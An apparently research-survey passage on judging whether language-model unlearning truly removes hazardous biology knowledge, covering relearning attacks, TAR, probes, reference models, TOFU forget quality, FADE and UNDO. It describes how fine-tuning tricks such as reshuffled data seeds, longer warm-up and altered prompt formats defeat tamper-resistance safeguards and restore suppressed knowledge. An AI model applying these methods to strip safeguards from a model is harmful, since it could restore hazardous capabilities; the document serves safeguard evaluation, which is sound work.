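An informal 2026 experiment detected this kind of repair by measuring MMLU before and after training. The experimenter took six published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn WMDP's biology material by a different method, and trained them on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The original model scored 73.2 per cent on WMDP biology.

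| Unlearning method | WMDP biology, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 47.3 → 41.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 → 54.1 | 24.9 → 54.7 |

RMU again looks like suppression. It regained 41 points on WMDP from training on arithmetic while its general accuracy fell slightly, so a general recovery can't explain the gain. The gradient-difference model gained 28 points on WMDP, but also 30 on MMLU. It had been at chance on everything, and the mathematics training raised its scores on both tests.

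Gradient difference must have left some of the biology knowledge in the model. School mathematics teaches no virology, yet the repaired model scored 54 per cent, well above the 40 or so that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored without the knowledge. It would be a mistake to say that the method hid the hazardous biology and left the rest alone, because it disabled the whole model, including the biology. For the NPO-ILU and IDK-AP models, even the survival of the knowledge is uncertain, because their final scores of 44 and 40 per cent are about what a working model without the knowledge might get.

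The repair is also a reason not to rely on damage as protection. The model was useless at the start of the experiment, and training it on a harmless dataset was enough to make it useful again.

### Right letters with the wrong reasons

A model's WMDP accuracy can also rise without the model regaining usable knowledge. The same experimenter tried another method of recovering knowledge, blocking the directions that unlearning had added to the activations, as in the earlier experiment on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy rose from 28.0 to 53.9 per cent for the RMU model and from 26.6 to 56.4 per cent for the NPO model. The NPO model had regained 64 per cent of the accuracy it had lost, but it wrote incoherent text whatever it was asked.

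The experimenter had the two RMU-type models write out their reasoning on questions where blocking the directions had changed the answer, and sorted the correct answers into three groups.

| Correct answers from | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the letter chosen | Reasoning contradicts the answer or is incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct all along | 63% | 0% | 37% |
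| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct all along | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Only 40 to 47 per cent of the recovered answers looked genuine. Contradictory reasoning was also common on questions that the models had answered correctly all along, while the untouched model contradicted itself about 7 per cent of the time. Much of the contradiction therefore comes from the damage done by unlearning rather than from false recovery.

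All these percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 answers in each row. The standard error is therefore about 9 points, and the difference between 40 and 63 per cent could be partly luck. The experimenter found a similar pattern after the mathematics training, in a smaller check where the grader knew which condition each answer came from. The samples are too small to estimate what share of recovered answers is genuine in general, but they show that a model can recover the correct letter without recovering the explanation.

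### When the attack itself breaks the model

A model that was in fair condition before the attack can also fail to relearn because the attack damages it. This seems to have happened in the evaluation of TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance), a safeguard for models whose weights the developer publishes. TAR first pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during its own training and adjusts the weights so that the attacked model still does badly. With $A$ for the set of simulated attacks and $S$ for the forget set, this second stage minimises

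$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim A,\;x\sim S}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta),x)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)\big].$$

For the biology version, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the negative entropy of the attacked model's predictions, so minimising it pushes the model's prediction for every next token towards a uniform distribution. TAR's developers tested it against 28 attacks and claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 training steps.

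Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, found that small changes to these attacks reversed the result. They reran three of the published attacks on a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model protected by TAR, using the TAR developers' own code. The developers had reported that two of the three failed completely and the third reached about 45 per cent on WMDP biology. Qi, Wei and colleagues changed only the order of the training data, shuffling it with five different random seeds because the original code could use the same order every time. For each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60 per cent.

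The remaining runs varied a great deal, and some failed, so a single run is a poor test. If an attack succeeds half the time, one attempt misses the weakness with probability 0.5, while five attempts all miss it with probability $0.5^5\approx 0.03$. An attacker can keep the best of several runs, so the evaluator should report the best result as well as the average.

Qi and colleagues also looked at why some runs failed. In the first few steps the gradients were enormous and the training loss shot up. They suspect that the resulting jumps in the weights broke the model. One published attack had used 30 steps of warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs gradually from near zero, followed by a constant rate. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps, which made the first updates much smaller, and then lowered the rate again. With that schedule the loss fell smoothly and the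 attack largely restored the model's accuracy every time. Training on TAR's own biology retain set, which shouldn't contain the hazardous material, also largely restored it.

If the suspicion is right, TAR seemed resistant partly because attackers broke their own copies of the model. That would hinder a careless attacker, but it wouldn't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. Testing the model's general abilities after each failed attack would have revealed the damage.

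The prompt format also changed the result. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the first published version of the model scored 24.0 per cent on the biology questions in the standard format. Adding the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8 per cent. When they put the questions in Llama's chat format and had people or GPT-4o find the answer in the written reply, the model scored above 45 per cent. A second version, which the developers had retrained after removing biology texts from the retain set, stayed near chance in every format.

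That second version paid for it in other ways. TAR's costs show up mostly outside MMLU.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Untouched | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (%) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| HumanEval, programming (%) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Perplexity of answers to harmless biology questions | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |

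Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats on each ability test and reported the better result, so these figures, if anything, understate the damage TAR does to a model's abilities. The second version lost about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU and almost all its ability to do school mathematics, because its written answers were often nonsense. It also gave garbled replies to harmless questions, such as what microbiology is. Its steadiness across formats may therefore be a sign of damage to its knowledge of biology as a whole.

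### Why probes can fail in the same way

Reading a model's activations with a probe avoids retraining the model, and so it avoids the risk of repairing or breaking it. But a probe still needs activations that carry information. If $h$ is the activation after a question, a linear probe gives each letter $\ell$ the score $w_\ell\cdot h+b_\ell$ and picks the highest. Suppose that damage has made the activations almost identical for all questions, equal to some fixed $\bar h$. The scores are then

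$$w_\ell\cdot\bar h+b_\ell ,$$

which don't depend on the question. The probe picks the same letter every time and scores about 25 per cent. More training for the probe won't help, because its input no longer distinguishes one question from another. The weights that used to supply the answer may be untouched.

RMU deliberately trains a model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a single vector. That may be why Li and colleagues' probes found so little hazardous knowledge in RMU models, although Łucki and colleagues recovered most of that knowledge by fine-tuning on only ten harmless passages.

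Probes can also err in the other direction. An activation contains thousands of numbers, and a probe with more inputs than training questions can fit almost any set of answers, so its accuracy only counts as evidence on questions it wasn't trained on. Even then, its accuracy may reflect clues such as the length of the options. A good check is to train the same kind of probe, at the same layer, on harmless questions that the original model could answer, such as history questions. If that probe fails too, the activations are too damaged for a failure on biology to be evidence of unlearning.

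### Controls for a relearning test

The easiest control is to measure general accuracy at the start of the attack, at several points during training and at the end. If it rises along with the forget score, that suggests the attack is repairing the model, and if it falls, the attack is breaking the model. The TAR figures show that MMLU isn't enough for this, so the evaluator should include at least one test that requires written answers, such as school mathematics.

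Comparing the shares that came back makes the first case easier to judge. If $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the WMDP scores of the original, unlearned and retrained models, the share regained is

$$\frac{w_2-w_1}{w_0-w_1},$$

and the same formula works for MMLU when unlearning lowered it substantially. In the mathematics experiment, the gradient-difference model regained 59 per cent of its loss on WMDP. It regained about 73 per cent on MMLU, if the original model scored the 65.7 per cent that Qi and colleagues measured. General ability came back at least as fully as the hazardous knowledge, so there is no sign that the method had treated biology differently.

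The evaluator should also ask some of the questions without answer options and have the replies read and judged by someone who doesn't know which model wrote them. These questions should include some that the model got right before the attack. Thirty answers are too few, but with 300 the standard error would be under 3 percentage points.

Neither control helps much when both scores stay low. A third control would help in that case. The evaluator would train the unlearned model on an unrelated subject, with the same learning rate and the same number of documents and steps as the attack, and see whether it learns. This control is inferred from the results above and is not an established procedure. Invented facts would suit it, such as the birth years of made-up people that Deeb and Roger used, because no model can know them beforehand. The evaluator would teach the facts as plain sentences,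 ask about them in another form, and train the untouched model the same way to show how much an undamaged model learns from that amount of training.

| Forget score after the attack | General ability | Unrelated facts | Most reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Learned | The knowledge was suppressed |
| Rises | Rises about as much | Any result | The attack repaired damage; only a score above that of an ignorant model shows that knowledge survived |
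| Stays low | Steady and high | Learned | Consistent with removal |
| Stays low | Low or falling | Not learned | The test says nothing about the knowledge |

The gradient-ascent model on Llama-3.1-8B would very probably fall in the last row. If a model can learn neither biology nor a list of birth years in 63 steps, the evaluator can conclude only that 63 steps are too few for it. The evaluator could then increase the number of steps until the model does learn the birth years, and repeat the attack with that many steps.

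The result in the third row still doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed. TAR trains a model to resist relearning specifically on hazardous text, so the model might learn birth years easily and still resist relearning the biology. Testing an unrelated subject rules out general damage, but only varied attacks, with different seeds, warm-ups and texts, can reveal an obstacle that protects one subject.

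## Reference models: what a forgetting claim should be compared with

Forgetting is better judged against reference models, whose state the evaluator already knows, than against chance accuracy. Many evaluations treat 25 per cent on WMDP as evidence of ignorance because nobody had a model that had never learned the material. That is the score expected from guessing on a four-choice test, and a broken model reaches it more reliably than one that only lacks the knowledge. A model that never learned the forget set shows what successful unlearning would look like, and a deliberately broken model tests whether the evaluation can recognise failure, because any sound evaluation has to reject it.

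### A model that never read the biology

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data are the closest thing to a reference for hazardous biology. The team used a Llama model to extract key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and treated any training document with two or more of these terms as suspect. Their strong filter discarded every suspect document, about 8 per cent of the main training data and 9 per cent of a smaller, higher-quality set used in the last stage of training. Their weak filter did the same to the main data, but sent suspect documents in the smaller set to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless.

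The filtered models and the baseline model share the same architecture, and each has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The baseline was trained on unfiltered text and scored about 50 per cent on WMDP biology. The baseline and the filtered models differ in little apart from the filtered documents, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing either with Zephyr-7B.

Filtering kept the models at chance on the cloze questions but not on the multiple-choice ones. O'Brien and colleagues saw no apparent loss on the non-biology parts of MMLU or on three tests of everyday reasoning and language.

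O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' WMDP scores unchanged, while the scores of models protected only by an added safeguard quickly recovered. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone who can run 100 can run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power.

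These results can serve as a target for unlearning methods. A researcher could unlearn biology from the unfiltered baseline and check whether it then behaves like the filtered model. It should score about 40 per cent on the original questions and 25 per cent on the cloze questions, gain nothing from Wikipedia text, and relearn the forget set as slowly as the filtered model does. O'Brien and colleagues released the models partly as a testbed for such work.

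The filtered models were not trained as chatbots, so they are a poor reference for conversational fluency. They also reflect their makers' decision about what counts as hazardous. A keyword filter removes some harmless documents too, so a model trained with the strong filter may know less ordinary virology than a developer would want. A reference model trained with a narrower filter would set a different target for how much related knowledge an unlearned model should keep.

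A model that lacks the knowledge isn't necessarily safe either. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt, so an attacker who already has the right paper can still get help in reading it.

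If an unlearned model can answer biology questions from a passage it has just read, it can still follow biology, so its low score without the passage probably reflects missing knowledge. A collapsed model would fail with or without the passage, and a model whose activations RMU has scrambled probably would too. Harmless abstracts from the same field might work for this check, so the evaluator wouldn't have to handle hazardous text.

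### TOFU's forget quality

Training a reference takes much less compute when the model learned the facts in fine-tuning, because researchers have to repeat only the fine-tuning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in its benchmark, for which GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune one model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They fine-tune the reference only on the rest.

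For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, Maini and colleagues take a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five false answers $\hat a$ with the same sentence pattern. The truth ratio is

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$. A model that knows the fact finds the true answer more probable, so $R$ is well below 1. For a model that doesn't, $R$ should usually be closer to 1.

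Computing $R$ for every forget question gives one distribution for the unlearned model and one for the reference. If $F_u(r)$ and $F_{\text{ref}}(r)$ are the shares of questions with a ratio of at most $r$, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between them,

$$D=\max_r\,\lvert F_u(r)-F_{\text{ref}}(r)\rvert .$$

Forget quality is the p-value for this gap. The 0.05 pass mark is lenient when the forget set is small. With two authors there are 40 questions, so each side has 40 ratios and a gap of up to about 0.3 passes. With 20 authors and 400 questions, the limit is about 0.1.

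Forget quality has an advantage over an ordinary forget score, on which lower usually counts as better. Turani and colleagues report results on MUSE, a benchmark that uses real news articles and books. A model retrained without the forgotten news articles still scored 33.1 on a measure of knowledge about them, presumably because some answers could be inferred or appeared elsewhere in its training data. Their own method scored 0.7, which would count as excellent forgetting on the score alone, although it left the model with far less of this knowledge than one that never trained on the articles. On the books, the gradient-based methods reduced this score to zero and left general utility at 52.7 or below, compared with 74.5 for the retrained model.

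### When the score improves and the match gets worse

However, forget quality is computed from only a few fixed answers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to unlearn 1 per cent of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Forget quality, reported as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, with zero being perfect, improved from −20.73 to −5.03. Yet in their published examples the model still recited the original answers word for word. Gradient ascent had changed the probabilities of the paraphrases used in the test more than that of the memorised wording.

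That is a problem with the scale more than with the test, because −5.03 is still well below −1.3, which corresponds to the 0.05 threshold. Someone using forget quality as a pass mark would have rejected this model, but someone ranking methods by it would have seen progress.

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which compares everything the two models might write. With $p_r$ for the reference's probabilities and $p_u$ for the unlearned model's, it is

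$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x\mid c)}{p_u(x\mid c)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x\mid c)}{p_r(x\mid c)}\right]$$

for a prompt $c$. The first term is large if the unlearned model finds the reference's answers improbable, and the second if the reference finds the unlearned model's answers improbable. Both are zero only when the models agree completely. Cho and colleagues estimate each term from 100 sampled answers per question. Because two training runs never give identical models, they also measure the distance between references trained with different random seeds, and use that as the realistic target.

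The table illustrates the idea with one question, about the profession of an invented author's father. The answers come from a reference model that was not trained on text about him. The numbers are negative log-probabilities, so a higher number means a less probable answer.

| Answer | Reference | Two other references | DPO | NPO | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professional videographer | 1.2 | 2.8, 6.4 | 14.4 | 25.1 | 1,856 |
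| A respected dermatologist in Taipei | 1.9 | 0.9, 1.7 | 20.6 | 29.9 | 2,112 |
| An accountant | 4.1 | 4.2, 6.8 | 13.8 | 25.2 | 1,608 |

The three reference models produce similar guesses, although none of them learned the answer. A value of 1.2 corresponds to a probability of 30 per cent, and 14.4 to less than one in a million. When given the same question, the gradient-ascent model repeatedly output "narratives".

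None of the five methods that Cho and colleagues tested brought a model as close to a reference as two references are to each other. NPO and DPO levelled off far above that distance, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved the model further away as unlearning went on. The older measures were most misleading for IHL (Inverted Hinge Loss). On the 10 per cent split it looked nearly optimal on both forget quality and general utility, but the resulting model answered the question about the father with a string of "the". Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in image generators, where one method got a perfect score from a style classifier for removing Van Gogh's style but left the model about twice as far from the reference as it had been before unlearning.

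FADE is good at rejecting broken models, but a large value could come from a model that is broken, refuses politely or still knows the answer. It also requires a reference model, which nobody has for most of the models that researchers test on WMDP. The language results come from one base model, unlearned at a single learning rate, so a run with a lower rate might end closer to the target.

### The same outputs from different weights

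In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately made an unlearned model match its reference. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean text, and a reference on the English half alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's predictions on both languages until almost no difference remained.

This model still held knowledge of Korean in its weights, although comparing outputs didn't reveal it. When Lee and colleagues trained it and the reference on Korean text for 500 steps, it learned the language much faster than the reference did. A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same reference, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference. The same thing happened when they made models forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

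An evaluator should attack the reference and the unlearned model in the same way and compare how fast each learns. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) similarly argues for comparing the unlearned model's internal representations with those of a retrained model. On this view, some difference is expected, and the evaluator should check whether it is random or has a structure that could help recover the forgotten data.

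Lee and colleagues turned their finding into a method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). They first suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, which gives weights $\theta_s$. Then they damage a copy of that model,

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_s+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network. Finally they repair the copy by training it to imitate the suppressed model. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, for example, every weight shrinks to 40 per cent of its value and receives a little noise. The repair brings back what the suppressed model still shows, while the hidden ability has nothing to restore it. More damage gives more resistance to relearning, but also makes the repair more expensive.

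Lee and colleagues had a reference model trained on perfectly filtered data, so they could score UNDO on a scale from 0 (mere suppression) to 1 (filtering). At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered model's resistance using 60 to 80 per cent of the compute needed for retraining. The models were small, and what to keep was cleanly separated from what to forget.

The WMDP results are weaker. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, which has no counterpart trained on filtered data, so they could show only that UNDO slowed relearning compared with other unlearning methods. UNDO also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability. They suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original training corpus, compared with 20 to 35 per cent in the smaller experiments.

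### A broken model that every evaluation should reject

Models known to have or lack certain knowledge can also be used to test the measures themselves. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on material containing the TOFU facts to be forgotten, and 30 on similar material without them. They rated each measure's faithfulness by the probability that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher for knowledge than one from the second, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. ROUGE, which counts wording shared with the correct answer, got 0.79. A model can score well on ROUGE by repeating parts of the answer that have nothing to do with the fact.

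They also test whether a measure is robust. If a model counts as having forgotten under the measure, it should still count as having forgotten after its weights are rounded to compress it. When the model relearns the facts, its score shouldn't rise faster than the reference's does. ROUGE scored 0.93 on the compression test. It scored 0.48 on the relearning test because many models that had passed under ROUGE regained the facts faster than the reference learned them.

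This is the right way to examine a measure, but the 30 models without the knowledge all come from ordinary training. A measure could separate the two groups perfectly and still pass a broken model, because a broken model would also score low on knowledge. The later *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) applies the same kind of test to models that handle images as well as text, and it excludes from its robustness test any unlearned model that lost more than 20 per cent of its utility. This is sensible for a relearning test, since a collapsed model can make one meaningless, but it also means that the measures are never tested on the models they are most likely to get wrong.

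In TOFU, Maini and colleagues include a model with random weights as a sanity check. They expect it to score low on utility but high on forget quality. If they are right, only the utility score would keep a broken model from passing.

Whether a broken model passes the forget quality test depends on how it is broken, so a forgetting claim should be compared with more than one broken model. If a model spread its probability evenly over all tokens, true and false answers would be equally probable for their length, and the ratio $R$ between them would be exactly 1 on every question. The reference model's ratios vary, so the largest gap between the two distributions would be at least one half, and a simple calculation suggests that the broken model would fail even with 40 questions. But a collapsed model in Turani and colleagues' tests passed with a p-value of 0.58.

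*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) includes checks for broken models in its verdict. A model passes only if it satisfies a membership criterion, is selective, keeps its utility and comes from a training run that didn't diverge. On both the retain set and a separate test set, perplexity may rise by at most 10 per cent over the model before unlearning, which allows the average loss per token to rise by only about 0.1. Each random seed gets a separate verdict, so a good run can't compensate for a collapsed one.

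An evaluator could easily make broken reference models by applying UNDO's damage formula to the original model, without the unlearning or the repair, and increasing $\alpha$ step by step. The resulting models would have growing general damage but no selective forgetting, so a sound evaluation should not score any of them as successful removal. This is a proposal, not an established procedure. It would be most useful for partial damage, where combined scores such as the harmonic mean go wrong. The set should also include models broken in other ways, such as one that has collapsed under gradient ascent.

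### What present evaluations support

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that some evaluations give the model substantial new information, so they reteach it what it may have forgotten. Many others depend on spurious correlations. Current methods may therefore overstate or understate the success of unlearning. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators give the model as little information as possible and take the downstream task into account.

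An evaluator can check whether a relearning attack simply taught the facts by running the same attack on a reference model that never had them. If the reference gains as much as the unlearned model, the attack taught the facts. Deeb and Roger ran this control, and a model that had never seen their invented birth years reached no more than 31 per cent. An attack that uses only five or ten passages also can't teach hundreds of answers. "Inconclusive" is therefore too strong a word for the finding that RMU mostly suppresses knowledge, though it fits relearning results that come from long training on the forget set without a control. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 300 million tokens, which would be a bad way to look for hidden knowledge, but they were measuring how hard it is to teach a model that lacks the knowledge.

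Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a retrained model, and they object that many papers make no comparison with a reference model. WMDP has no reference model, and some papers that use TOFU leave out the one it provides and count wrong answers as forgetting. Yoon and colleagues ask anyone who claims unlearning to name a reference, say what it approximates, and measure both forgetting and utility against it. If full retraining is too expensive, a smaller retraining study or a version of the model saved before it saw the data could stand in. Without any such reference, the claim should be about non-disclosure instead of unlearning.

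They also consider keeping "unlearning" as a general term and adding qualifiers such as "data" or "behaviour", which they find reasonable if each qualifier has its own guarantee and baseline. This compromise seems the most practical, because the choice of reference model matters more than the name. For hazardous knowledge, a model retrained without a specific list of documents would be the wrong reference, since it could learn the same facts from other documents. The filtered models are more suitable because their training data was filtered by subject.

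Yoon and colleagues take seriously the argument that it may be enough for a model not to answer. They agree that non-disclosure is valuable and often sufficient when the goal is only to control outputs, but they object to presenting it as proof that the data's influence is gone.

The filtered models strengthen the case for suppression because they show that it can keep a model from using information in its prompt, which ignorance can't do. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering the training data with circuit breaking, which trains a model to change its activations on hazardous text so that they no longer resemble the original ones. Models with filtering alone could use an abstract in the prompt, but the combined models largely could not. However, no model withstood further training followed by the same open-book questions.

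A developer who claims only to suppress knowledge needs to show how often the suppression fails. Turani and colleagues' GUARD-IT, which steers the model's activations only when a question resembles the forget set, lowered Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1 to 26.5 per cent and its MMLU score by less than a point. They acknowledge that anyone with the weights can recover the original model. On TOFU, the steering switched on for 86 per cent of forget questions, and for 74 per cent when the questions were wrapped in common jailbreak prompts. The unmodified model answered the rest, so the switch-on rate under attack is more informative for this kind of claim than a score near chance.
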